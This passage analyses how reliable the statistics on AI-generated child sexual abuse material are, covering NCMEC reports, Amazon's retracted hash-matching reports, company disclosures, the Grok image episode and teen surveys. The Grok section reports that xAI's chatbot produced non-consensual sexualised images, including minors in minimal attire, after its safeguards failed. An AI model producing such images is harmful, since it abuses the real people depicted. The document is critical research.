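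These descriptions could refer to quite different events. Altering an abuse image with AI creates a new one, which counts as AI-generated CSAM under the usual definitions. "Engaging" with a file might mean only that someone uploaded a known abuse photograph to an AI service, whose scanner detected it. That is also a serious crime, but it doesn't add to the amount of AI-made material. "Without text prompts included" is ambiguous too, because the user may have typed nothing or the company may have left the text out of its report. If all 145,000 were alterations, at least 152,000 reports would concern AI-generated CSAM. If most were uploads that a scanner caught, the material was mainly old photographs of real children. Since the 145,000 make up four-fifths of the 182,000, that total is a poor measure of how much AI-generated CSAM offenders are making.

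### Amazon's million reports

The surge became public in July 2025, when the New York Times reported that companies had sent NCMEC 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, seven times the total for all of 2024. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A day later, the newspaper added a correction to say that the reports covered both AI-generated material and attempts to create it, but this was still wrong about most of the reports.

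NCMEC did little to correct the impression and called the increase alarming in a blog post. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* treated the half-year data as a sign of surging "AI-generated exploitation". The sponsors of a US Senate bill cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading fast. Their bill was about keeping CSAM out of AI systems, so the true origin of the reports would have been more relevant to it than the spread of AI-generated material.

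Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports made in the first half of 2025, or 78%. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn recalls wondering for months what Amazon could be doing to produce so many. Amazon AI Services had gone from 30,759 reports in 2024, about 84 a day, to more than 2,000 a day. Amazon's total for the year implies that it filed about 718,000 reports in the second half, or 3,900 a day.

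Bloomberg published the explanation in a January 2026 investigation, reprinted by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Before training its models on data from outside sources, including the public web, the company had scanned the data with a hash-matching tool, then removed and reported files that matched known abuse imagery. The spokesperson said the tool used an "over-inclusive threshold" and produced many false positives.

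At that point the reports appeared to be mostly real abuse photographs, with some mistakes. In a letter written on the day of the Bloomberg story, Pfefferkorn described all 380,000 as known CSAM of real victims, but in an update on 30 January she noted that many may not have been CSAM. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon on 8 April to ask about its reporting. Amazon (2026) replied two weeks later that it had reported 1,098,047 files through the account in 2025 and, after people reviewed them, confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. It retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%.

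If the error rate was the same all year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports behind the July headline concerned actual CSAM, and according to Amazon, none of it was AI-generated. The retracted reports made up about 5% of all 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2025.

A working tool can have an error rate of 99.6% if its filter is loose and the thing it looks for is very rare. A tool with a threshold must use something like perceptual hashing, which compares fingerprints of images, and its operator chooses how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. Amazon says in its account of its 2025 child-safety work that it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, the tool wrongly flagged about one item in 1,800, and about one in 457,000 was confirmed CSAM. False matches outnumbered real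 ones by about 250 to one.

Such a filter is reasonable for cleaning training data, because wrongly discarding a million pictures out of billions does a company almost no harm. But it is a bad basis for sending reports to a body that passes them to police. Amazon could have removed every match at once and reported only those that a person had confirmed, as it already did for its consumer photo service. Its caution is partly excusable, since failing to report CSAM can bring a company legal trouble, while over-reporting mostly burdens someone else.

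The reports were also nearly useless to investigators, even where the match was correct. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they contained neither the file nor its hash. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that NCMEC could do nothing with them because Amazon gave almost no information about where the material had come from. Amazon replied that it did not have that information because of how it had obtained the files. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* includes a further statement in which Amazon said it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the account in 2024, and had kept the account separate so that these reports would not dilute its other reports.

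By April Amazon could give NCMEC web addresses for some of the confirmed files, which is hard to reconcile with its January position. NCMEC uses such addresses to ask websites to remove images. In 2025 it sent more than 172,000 removal notices, and sites took the material down in 2.6 days on average. Some of the 4,376 confirmed files may have stayed online for months because the reports omitted their addresses. NCMEC has since noted significant improvements in Amazon's reporting in early 2026.

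### One checkbox, several meanings

Amazon's reports were counted in the AI statistics because of a checkbox on the CyberTipline form labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed NCMEC and several companies for a study published in May 2025 and found that companies tick the box for different reasons. A tick may mean that a user made abuse imagery with AI, typed a request for it, or uploaded a known abuse image together with a request, or that the company found old material in its training data. Unless the company explains the reason in a free-text box, NCMEC cannot tell these reports apart.

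Pfefferkorn argues that NCMEC should change the form because it designed the form and had known about the ambiguity for at least a year. She also faults it for leaving a false impression uncorrected for six months while legislators were drafting policy. NCMEC replied that it had begun modernising the reporting system, a project that would take several years and allow more detailed reports. It also pointed out that even a better form would yield only what companies choose to enter, and that Amazon had chosen to enter very little. NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only about a week earlier.

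Both sides have a point, but the form matters more in this case than NCMEC's reply suggests. Amazon's reports were probably automated, and its software could just as easily have selected a different option. An option for material found in training data would have kept the reports out of the July headlines, even if Amazon had added nothing else. It would not have revealed the false positives or supplied the missing addresses. If Amazon did explain in 2024 that the reports would come from scanned third-party data, NCMEC could have separated them in its half-year figures without a new form.

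Pfefferkorn goes further in her January update, concluding that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were "very low-volume". Techdirt's article draws the same conclusion. Both rely on McNulty's remark to Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The remark follows a passage about how Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic check their training data, so McNulty probably meant training-data reports. NCMEC's later breakdown supports this reading. It lists about 12,000 training-data reports from companies other than Amazon, roughly 1% of Amazon's number, but almost 400,000 AI-related reports of all kinds, excluding Amazon's.

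The half-year figures already pointed to some growth. Excluding Amazon's 380,000, companies had filed 105,000 AI-related reports by the end of June 2025, most of them from OpenAI, compared with at most 67,000 in all of 2024. The annual total implies roughly 295,000 more in the second half, although NCMEC may have reclassified some reports between the two counts. Pfefferkorn is right that at least 78% of the 485,000 half-year reports had nothing to do with AI-generated CSAM. It is still unknown how many of the others did, and with 200,000 unclear reports for the year, "very low-volume" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

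### Files that NCMEC labelled as AI-generated

Counts of files avoid some of these problems, because someone has looked at the picture and judged how it was made. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC counted about 1.57 million AI-related reports, or 470,000 without Amazon's 2025 submissions. In those years its staff labelled 158,000 files as AI-generated, and companies flagged 11,000. Even on the lower total of reports, companies flagged one file for every 43 AI-related reports. The checkbox for whole reports therefore greatly overstates the amount of AI-generated material, and the flag for single files greatly understates it.

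Companies may leave the flag blank because they don't know whether AI was used. A social network that detects an abuse image in a private account often can't tell how it was made, and checking would mean paying staff to look at it. An AI company whose own product made the image doesn't have this problem. NCMEC treats the gap as evidence that its staff identify AI material at a much higher rate than the companies do, and says that police need the labels to decide which reports to pursue first. An officer who mistakes a synthetic image for a photograph may spend weeks searching for a child who does not exist.

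The 158,000 figure is also uncertain because NCMEC does not explain how its staff recognise AI imagery, and the IWF's analysts increasingly cannot do so by eye. Nor does it say whether the figure includes copies, so a widely shared AI image could count once or hundreds of times.

NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, and 77.1 million from when it began labelling to the end of that year. The 158,000 AI files come from three years of reports, so they must make up between 0.2% and 1.1% of the files labelled in those years. The IWF's 2025 figure was somewhat higher, at 1.6% of images and videos, but both organisations found that AI-generated material was a small part of what their staff examined.

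The file count also suggests that 7,000 is an undercount of the reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. Company reports contained just under three files on average in 2025, so 7,000 of them would hold about 20,000 files, far fewer than the 158,000 AI-generated files received. Some of those files arrived in 2023 and 2024, and some reports are much larger than average, but many of the files probably came in reports that NCMEC placed in other categories, most likely the unclear ones.

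### Childlight's 8,411%

On 16 November 2026 Childlight, a child-safety research institute at the University of Edinburgh, released its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*. The index's web page opens with a rise of 8,411% in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally".

The percentage comes from NCMEC's figures. Going from 4,700 reports to 400,000 is an increase of 8,411%. With the original 1.5 million, the increase would have been more than 31,800%, so Childlight evidently used the total without Amazon's reports. That was the right choice, since Amazon had retracted nearly all of them by then. The last digits are not meaningful because both counts are rounded. If the true count for 2023 was 4,650 or 4,750, the result would change by about 90 percentage points.

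The sum is much more accurate than its label. Of the 400,000 AI-related reports, 7,000 clearly concern AI-generated CSAM, and half do not show how AI was involved. "Globally" is partly accurate. In 2025, 77% of the CyberTipline's reports concerned users outside the United States, but it relies mainly on American companies, so its data cover little of what happens in countries where people mostly use local services.

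According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), Childlight's researchers caution in their index that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM, and they discuss Amazon's 1.1 million reports separately. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) adds that the researchers think better detection may account for part of the rise. They had made a similar point about different data earlier in the year, in *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), which found that hotline analysts were tagging more material as AI-generated or virtual between 2023 and 2024 but noted that the analysts might simply be getting better at recognising it.

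The press was mostly more precise than the institute's own headline. Even IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026), despite its alarming title, calls the reports "AI-linked" and explains that they went to a US hotline. Coverage of the previous year's index was less accurate. The Christian Institute's *AI child abuse content soars over 1,300 per cent across the globe* misreported the increase from 4,700 to 67,000 reports as a worldwide rise of 1,325% in the material itself. Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) correctly describes the same percentage as a rise in reports involving generative AI, and notes that it also reflects how fast the technology is spreading.

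That remark is a good reason to distrust any percentage change measured from 2023. NCMEC had only just begun counting AI-related reports, and companies could not flag individual files as AI-generated until October of that year. Far fewer people used AI services then, and fewer companies had products that could lead to such reports. A service that gains users and starts scanning their uploads will report more abuse material even if the proportion of its users who are offenders stays the same.

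The 2024 total is a better base, though Amazon's reports complicate it too. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year, probably from the same scanning of training data. If NCMEC included them all in its total of 67,000, only about 36,000 came from other sources, and the rise from 2023 was about 670% excluding Amazon's reports, instead of 1,325%. Amazon's published retraction covers only 2025, so the 2024 total may still include thousands of false matches.

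Excluding Amazon's reports from 2025, AI-related reports rose about sixfold from the published 2024 total, or elevenfold if Amazon's reports are also excluded from 2024. False matches from Amazon cannot explain this increase. But NCMEC gives only totals for the earlier years, and these do not show whether users were making more AI-generated CSAM, uploading more old material to AI services, or doing much the same as before on services that had begun to report it. Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of real children and mixtures of the two. These would help with files that someone has examined, but for the 200,000 unclear reports, NCMEC would first need companies to explain what the user did and whether the AI produced anything.

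## What do AI companies' own reports show, and what do they miss?

NCMEC's national total combines different kinds of reports from different kinds of companies, so it helps to look at companies individually. OpenAI sent 75,027 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content such as images and videos. MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*, citing Wired, reports an 80-fold increase from a year earlier, which implies about 940 reports in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for January to June 2026, both 69% more than in the same months of 2025.

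### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that staff report all CSAM they find, "including uploads and requests", and ban the accounts involved. A report may include details of the user and the child, along with the illegal material. Uploading an old photograph of abuse adds to the total, as does typing a request that ChatGPT refuses, although neither produces AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI concedes that no safeguards are foolproof, but its half-yearly totals do not separate blocked attempts from cases in which a model produced something illegal, or uploads from requests. The number of cases in which a model produced something illegal would be the most useful for judging the product.

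The totals also don't show how many people were involved. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or file, and it sends supplementary reports when it learns more about grave cases, such as ongoing abuse. A picture found in two accounts is counted twice. The numbers of reports and pieces of content are nearly equal, which may mean that most reports concern a single file, though a mix of reports with no files and reports with dozens would produce the same totals. At least 468 of the reports from early 2025 must have contained no file.

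The total probably leaves out some misuse. OpenAI bans users who try to draw its models into sexual stories or role-play about children, but says it reports such accounts when "apparent CSAM is involved". Text-only cases may therefore lead to a ban but no report. On the same page, OpenAI also promises to report anyone who attempts to generate exploitative material, a broader category than CSAM, so it isn't clear which cases staff report.

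NCMEC's 2025 categories don't show what OpenAI's reports were about. Excluding Amazon's reports, the four categories with a fairly clear meaning (training data, generating or possessing, attempts with a file and a prompt, and other uses such as chat) total about 52,000. OpenAI alone filed 75,027 reports in half a year. If all of those counted as AI-related, at least 23,000 must be among the 145,000 reports about files without text prompts or the 200,000 in which AI's role is unclear.

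### Why the number rose

The number of reports a company files is roughly the product of four quantities:

reports = users × share of users who offend × share of offenders detected × reports per detected offender

If each of the four factors had tripled in a year, the total would have risen 81-fold. An 80-fold increase therefore doesn't require any one of them, or the number of offenders, to have risen 80-fold.

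Growth in users must explain some of the 80-fold rise, but ChatGPT was already one of the most widely used AI services in early 2024, so its user base cannot have grown nearly that much. If, for illustration, it had grown fivefold, the other three quantities would together still have to account for a 16-fold rise.

Image features are harder to assess because they affect both misuse and detection. A chatbot that accepts pictures gives offenders a new way to misuse it, and OpenAI has seen users upload existing abuse material for ChatGPT to respond to. But an uploaded picture is much easier to detect than a suspicious sentence, since a computer can compare it with a list of known files. If OpenAI's users moved from typing to uploading, reports could rise steeply even if the same people were offending.

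Better scanning could also have increased the number of reports. OpenAI matches uploads against its own list of known CSAM and one from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds detection software. It also uses a Thorn classifier, a program that estimates whether a picture nobody has assessed is likely to be CSAM, and other classifiers that check what users type. Staff review what these tools flag. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also mentions blocklists from the IWF. Both descriptions date from autumn 2025, after the rise, and neither says when OpenAI introduced each tool, so nobody outside the company can check whether reports jumped when the scanning improved.

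The law also changed in May 2024, after most of the first half of that year had passed. Shehan notes in Senate testimony that the REPORT Act then required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. The new requirement may have added some reports about conversations, but it cannot explain much of the increase if most of OpenAI's reports concern an image or video.

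The best clue is the low starting point of five reports a day. That is very few for a service of ChatGPT's size, and OpenAI was more likely missing a lot of misuse in early 2024 than hosting hardly any. The slower growth since then fits this explanation, because a new tool or feature can raise a count sharply once before growth slows, whereas a rapid spread of offending would probably not have slowed from 80-fold to 69% within a year. Neither clue is conclusive. Misuse may well have risen too, and the two half-years do not show what happened between them.

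Readers could tell most of these causes apart if OpenAI published a few more numbers. The number of accounts it reported, split by whether the user uploaded material, made a request that was refused or succeeded in generating material, would show whether a larger share of users was offending if OpenAI also gave its number of active users. The share of uploads that matched known files would help too, because those matches show that old material is circulating, regardless of any change in AI-generated material.

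### Comparing companies

The count for another AI developer, Elon Musk's xAI, is similar. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) gives NCMEC's 2025 figures for several companies and NCMEC's assessment of how useful their reports were. NCMEC separately lists the companies that filed at least 100 reports, most of which lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place.

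| Account | Period | Reports | Usefulness to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to June 2025 | 75,027 | Not on NCMEC's 2025 list of companies that mostly left out locations |
| xAI | 2025 | more than 135,000 | More than 90% not actionable at first |
| Invoke AI, an image-generation company | 2025 | 2,838 | None had a usable location |
| Character Technologies, a chatbot company | 2025 | at least 100 | More than half lacked adequate location details |
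| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | 1.1 million | None actionable, and nearly all later retracted |

Developers that also run social networks are difficult to include. Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, but most presumably came from Facebook, Instagram and its other established services, so the total is almost useless for assessing Meta's AI products.

Report counts can't be used to rank even the companies in the table by danger. NCMEC's *Data Insights* states that its statistics are not a comprehensive indicator of "how much (or how little)" exploitation takes place on a platform. Suppose offenders try 10,000 times in a year to make abuse imagery with each of two image generators. The first company checks every request, blocks 9,900 and reports all 10,000. The second checks nothing, so its software produces 10,000 illegal images and it files no reports. A table of reports would make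 the first company look far worse, although its product made one-hundredth as many images. A third company might have no reports because it has no offenders among its users, and the table could not distinguish it from the second.

When the source of Amazon's reports became public in January 2026, Pfefferkorn worried that customers looking for a safe AI tool might avoid a company because it had checked its training data. A high number of reports is good evidence that a company looks for abuse material, but it may be looking in the wrong places, filing duplicates or leaving out information police need.

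The xAI reports illustrate the last problem. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC met xAI staff in 2025 about reports that didn't identify users well enough for police to act. The committee says xAI resubmitted its past reports with fuller details only after NCMEC eventually had to go to X Corp., the company behind the social network X. Fernández (2026), replying to the committee for xAI, describes a smoother process, in which the company received NCMEC's feedback in late 2025, "promptly arranged" a meeting and had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users by 10 January 2026.

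If the resubmission covered all of the 2025 reports, as the committee's account implies, xAI had filed nearly five reports for each user. The true ratio could be lower, because the 135,000 reports may include some of the resubmissions. Either way, they probably represent far fewer than 135,000 offenders.

The xAI reports may also explain part of the national breakdown. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists the inclusion of users' image-generation prompts among the improvements xAI made after the inquiry, so its earlier reports evidently often lacked them. Apart from Amazon's reports, NCMEC's largest clearly labeled category in 2025 was the 145,000 reports about files "without text prompts". xAI's 135,000 reports could make up much of that category, though they could equally be among the 200,000 unclear reports. Placing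 them in the "without text prompts" category is a guess based on the sizes and descriptions, and NCMEC has not confirmed it. If it is right, the national data on how offenders use AI partly reflects what one company left out of its reports.

### Software that nobody monitors

All of these companies run their models on servers they own or rent, so each request passes through a system the company can check. A company can see less when another business builds an app on its model. OpenAI, for example, receives the app's requests but may not know which users sent them. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers recommends linking every upload to a user and sending OpenAI an identifier with each request to help it detect abuse. OpenAI also tells developers about offending users it notices, and bans apps whose owners persistently fail to act.

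The developer of an openly released model may see none of what people make with it, because anyone can download the model and run it on a private computer without sending requests or images through a company's servers. Federal law requires companies to report the material they know about, so a developer that doesn't know of any illegal images will report zero, however many people make with its model.

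Some of those images surface later, for example when an offender posts them on a site that IWF analysts search or stores them with an online service that scans uploads. In the second case, the report comes from the storage company, which often cannot tell that AI made the image. That may be one reason companies flagged so few of the files that NCMEC staff labelled as AI-generated. Watermarks can identify only the output of models whose makers add them, as Amazon does with an invisible mark in every picture its own image models produce.

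IWF analysts found 202 customised models on offer on a dark web forum in December 2025, which is the best evidence that offenders use privately run software. A mainstream chatbot generally runs only its owner's models, so people who exchange customised ones must mostly intend to use them elsewhere. The number of models doesn't measure how many people used them or how many images those people made, but it is a reason not to assume that the largest companies' reports cover most of the production of AI-generated CSAM.

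Police seizures come closer to measuring private use, since officers can examine the offender's device. About 200 officers a week send seized material to NCMEC for help identifying children, according to Shehan. US law does not require them to do so, and until early 2026 they had to copy the files to a physical drive and mail it, which many forces could not afford. NCMEC opened an electronic system on 29 January 2026. A regular count of AI-generated files in these submissions would include material that no company ever saw. It would still cover only offenders whom police had caught, many of them because a company reported them.

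### The Grok images

Company reports fail to reveal some material made with mainstream image generators, as well as material made with privately run software. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Because xAI had built Grok into X, many of the images appeared in public, where outsiders could see its failures directly.

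The earliest widely cited estimate covered people of all ages, not just children. The Christian Post's *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged in 2025* reports that Copyleaks, which makes AI-detection software, estimated in December that Grok was producing one non-consensual sexualised image a minute. That would be 1,440 a day.

Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI and cited reports that Grok had produced thousands of images of children "in minimal attire", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They also argued that xAI had deliberately built models that could produce explicit content, and that Grok made such images available at "the click of a button". The letter is an accusation, not the result of an investigation, and it relies on other people's counts for the number of images.

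Converting a rate for all sexualised images into a number for children requires an estimate of the share that shows children, usually made by judging apparent age in a sample. If that share were 2%, a figure invented for illustration, the Copyleaks rate would give about 29 images of children a day, or 2,000 in ten weeks. For the "thousands" to have appeared within a few weeks, the share or the rate must have been considerably higher, or the people counting must have used a broader definition. Small errors in judging age would also matter a great deal, because reviewers who mistook one adult in 50 for a child would find a 2% share even in a sample without any children.

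"Minimal attire" is also a looser description than CSAM. Some of these images may have been illegal, depending on what they showed and where, while others would fit the IWF's separate class of exploitative images, which the IWF excludes from its CSAM totals. Adding the thousands of Grok images to the IWF's 8,029 items would combine counts based on different definitions. A count of public posts also misses whatever users generated in private. OpenAI notes that US law forbids testing models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, so researchers cannot easily fill that gap with experiments.

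The evidence that Grok's safeguards failed is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many images it produced. Reuters reported on 2 January 2026 that Grok had produced a statement attributing images of minors in minimal clothing to lapses in safeguards. That statement is weak evidence of the cause, because a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour may be plausible without being true. But xAI then said it had changed Grok to stop users generating images of people in minimal clothing, which would have been unnecessary if the existing controls had worked.

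In *Grok CSAM Enforcement Letter*, Winters (2026) wrote for the Consumer Federation of America that regulators in India, Canada, the UK and elsewhere in Europe had already begun to act, and he called for public investigations by the offices he was addressing. The letter links to a consumer coalition's August 2025 request for an investigation of Grok's "spicy" mode, made months before the images drew wide attention.

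Basic facts about xAI's own monitoring were still missing in spring. In April, Senator Ossoff's office asked in its *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026) how many reports X and xAI had received in the past year about people using Grok to make nude or sexually explicit images, what the companies had done about them and how many staff worked on the problem. The answers would be more useful for understanding the episode than xAI's CyberTipline total, which does not show how often Grok complied with a request. The public learned of the failure from pictures on X, even though xAI had filed an average of 370 reports a day in 2025.

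The total rose afterwards. According to Fernández, xAI filed more than 127,000 reports between 1 January and 22 April 2026. That is about 1,130 a day, three times the 2025 average, and more in under four months than OpenAI filed in six. Fernández does not mention the image episode in the letter. Misuse in January and the "proactive monitoring" of public interactions with Grok that Fernández describes may each account for part of the increase. Some of the 127,000 reports could also be about 2025, because xAI was still resubmitting old reports in the first days of January.

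## How are children harmed?

NCMEC's number of identified victims is the closest figure to a count of children, rather than of reports or files. Investigators have identified more than 275 real children who were victims of AI-generated CSAM, but NCMEC gives two periods for this figure. Its 2025 CyberTipline report counts from 2023, when NCMEC began tracking AI, while its page on generative AI says "in 2024 and 2025 alone". Both can be true if investigators identified hardly anyone in 2023, which is plausible because NCMEC received only 4,700 AI-related reports that year.

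In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. NCMEC doesn't give the proportion, and it would be hard to generalise from. Police can connect a relative's pictures to a child much more easily than pictures a stranger copied from social media, so children who knew the offender are probably overrepresented among the identified victims. NCMEC also calls these victims "direct", which suggests that the number excludes survivors whose old abuse images offenders have reworked.

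### Survivors of earlier abuse

Offenders use AI to alter existing abuse images, and they build customised models from such images to produce new pictures of the same child. These pictures show the survivor as a child in abuse that never took place, even if the survivor is now an adult. Hash matching usually misses the new pictures. NCMEC knows of one child whose abuse imagery has circulated for 20 years, and AI lets offenders keep adding to such a collection long after the abuse has ended.

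There is strong evidence that offenders use AI to make new abuse material from images of real victims. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) have recognised survivors in AI-generated pictures of events that never happened, and have seen offenders use AI to sharpen old, low-quality abuse footage. The IWF says images of real abuse victims are "often" used to train AI models.

Nobody has published figures for how often offenders use AI to imitate known victims, or how many survivors this affects. Analysts found 202 customised models on one forum, some imitating known victims, some imitating child actors or other children in the public eye, and some not imitating anyone in particular. The IWF doesn't break the total down. Even a full breakdown would not give the number of survivors, because several people may have built models of the same well-known victim. NCMEC's 145,000 reports about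 users engaging with or altering abuse files are too ambiguous to provide either figure.

Offenders were altering abuse photographs long before generative AI. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) describes the older methods as slow, dependent on skill and usually crude, so AI has made altered images easier to produce and more convincing. Reusable AI models that generate images of a particular child are closer to being new. A hotline can have an edited photograph removed, but a model on a private computer can keep producing new pictures even after a hotline has removed all the earlier ones.

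### Ordinary photographs and nudify apps

AI has also widened the range of children offenders can target, because they can now make a realistic nude image of a child who has never been abused or taken a nude picture. A single ordinary photograph may be enough. NCMEC is following cases across the United States in which people, "oftentimes classmates or peers", use nudify apps to make and spread such images, but it hasn't published a count. Britain plans to ban the apps, according to the IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025).

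Most of what is known about the classmates comes from two American surveys by Thorn. In both, 2% of young people said they had used technology to make a deepfake nude, a realistic fake nude of a real person. That is a very small group to learn from, about 13 of the 657 teenagers who answered in the more recent survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Those who admitted it in the earlier survey said they found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media, so they needed neither technical skill nor contact with other offenders. Thorn lists sexual curiosity, peer pressure and bullying as possible motives.

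Some teenagers don't know that it is a crime for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor. In the earlier survey, 20% of those aged 13 to 17 thought it was legal, and another 2% thought it depended on the situation. This finding offers some hope, because a school can correct a false belief about the law far more easily than it can deter a determined adult offender.

Thorn also asked young people whether such images harm the person shown, and 84% said yes. Asked why, 31% of them mentioned emotional or psychological effects, 30% mentioned damage to the person's reputation, and 25% said that viewers believe the picture is real. Among the 9% who saw no harm, the most common reason was that the image is fake. But if classmates believe a fake is real, it can humiliate a child just as a photograph would, and a 15-year-old girl in the survey pointed out that the victim cannot prove it is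 false.

These answers are opinions from a general sample, most of whom had never been targeted. Thorn found only 82 respondents who had been, too few to show reliably what happened to them afterwards. Of these, 84% had looked for some kind of help, such as blocking an account or telling a parent.

### Children's own reports in Britain

The IWF and Childline, a British helpline for children, run Report Remove, a service for people under 18 who fear that a sexual image of them is spreading. The child submits the image or its web address and does not have to give a name. If the image is criminal, the IWF tries to have it removed and sends its hash to technology companies so they can block further uploads.

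Since 2025, children have been able to mark an image as faked. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the results for all reports and for those in which analysts found criminal imagery.

| Report Remove | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with imagery the child believed to be faked | 397 | 420 |
| Of these, reports with criminal imagery | 221 | 268 |

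Analysts confirmed only that the images in the second row were illegal, although the press release describes them as "confirmed" AI or otherwise manipulated imagery. The child judges whether an image was faked, and the label also covers ordinary photo editing. Children can judge this better than analysts in one respect, because they usually know whether they ever posed for such a picture. Some may be wrong, or may call a real picture fake out of embarrassment. Hardly any child could know which software an offender used.

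Report Remove received 420 reports of faked images in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the year's total would reach 840, just over twice the 2025 number. Part of that increase comes from more children using the service. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, the service received 1,894 reports of all kinds in 2025, 66% more than in 2024, and the IWF thinks its publicity work with schools and police probably contributed. The IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* links an awareness campaign with a 77% rise in reports. If total reports in the first half of 2026 were 77% above the average half of 2025, there were about 1,680, and 25% of them involved faked images, compared with 21% in 2025. On that assumption, most of the growth in reports of faked images would come from wider use of the service, and a smaller part from faked images becoming more common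 among the reports.

### What surveys of children find

A hotline learns of a case only if someone reports it or an analyst comes across it. Surveys avoid this problem by asking children directly, but they rely on the children's answers. The table shows the results of three recent surveys, the last from UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
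|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, including 724 under 18 | Being the target of a deepfake nude | 6%, and also 6% of those under 18 |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes" of them | 4% |
| UNICEF, published February 2026 | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries | Having their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year | Up to 4%, depending on the country |

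UNICEF, which did the research with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, announced that at least 1.2 million children had "disclosed" such an experience. Interviewers spoke to about 11,000 children, and the researchers estimated the 1.2 million by applying each country's percentage to its population of young internet users. The samples were nationally representative, which makes this the best of the three surveys for estimating how common the experience is. But in a sample of 1,000 children, 4% is only 40 children, and the true rate could easily be between 3% and 5%. The figure of one in 25 applies only to the worst-affected countries.

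Thorn recruited its respondents from people who had signed up to take surveys, then weighted the answers to match the American population. These respondents may differ from other teenagers in ways that weighting cannot correct. The drop from 6% to 4% is not good evidence of a decline, because those figures represent roughly 43 teenagers in one survey and 26 in the other, a difference that chance alone could produce.

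The United States has a little over 20 million people aged 13 to 17. If 4% of them have been targeted, that is more than 800,000 teenagers, about 3,000 times the 275 victims investigators have identified.

The figure of 800,000 is probably too high. When 96% of respondents haven't had an experience, a few careless answers can inflate the result a lot. If 2% of teenagers ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, they would make up half of the reported victims. Thorn removed bots and inattentive respondents, but it probably missed some.

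Only 12% of the teenagers in the 2024 survey personally knew someone who had been targeted while under 18, which is also hard to reconcile with a high rate. Suppose that each teenager would hear about any such case among 20 friends and classmates. If 6% of teenagers were victims, about 70% of respondents should have known at least one. Under the same assumption, the 12% figure implies a rate of about 0.6%. Either most victims keep the experience from their friends, which is quite possible with something so humiliating, or the 6% is much too high. Victims may also be concentrated in a few schools, which would explain some of the gap.

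The rate could also be too low, because a child can't report an image they have never seen. In the 2025 survey, 13% of teenagers weren't sure whether they had ever seen a deepfake nude of another young person, so evidently many can't tell. But even 0.6% of American teenagers is more than 120,000 people, over 400 times the number of identified victims. The surveys aren't precise enough to show whether the true number is 100,000 or 800,000, but they make a number in the hundreds very unlikely.

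Several things must happen before NCMEC counts a child, which helps explain the gap. First, the child or someone else must discover the image and tell an adult. The adult must then go to the police rather than settle the matter with the school or the other family. Investigators must establish who the child is and that AI was involved, and that information must reach NCMEC. If a third of the cases reaching each of these four stages passed it, about one in 80 would be counted. IWF analysts are also unlikely to find the images, since pictures shared in private messages at a school may never appear on a public webpage. Some deepfake nudes may also fall short of the legal definition of CSAM, depending on what they show.

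Requests for help also suggest a larger problem. NCMEC's Take It Down service, which helps people remove explicit images of themselves from before they turned 18, received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025. The service accepts both real and AI-made images, and NCMEC has not published how many of the submissions were AI-made.

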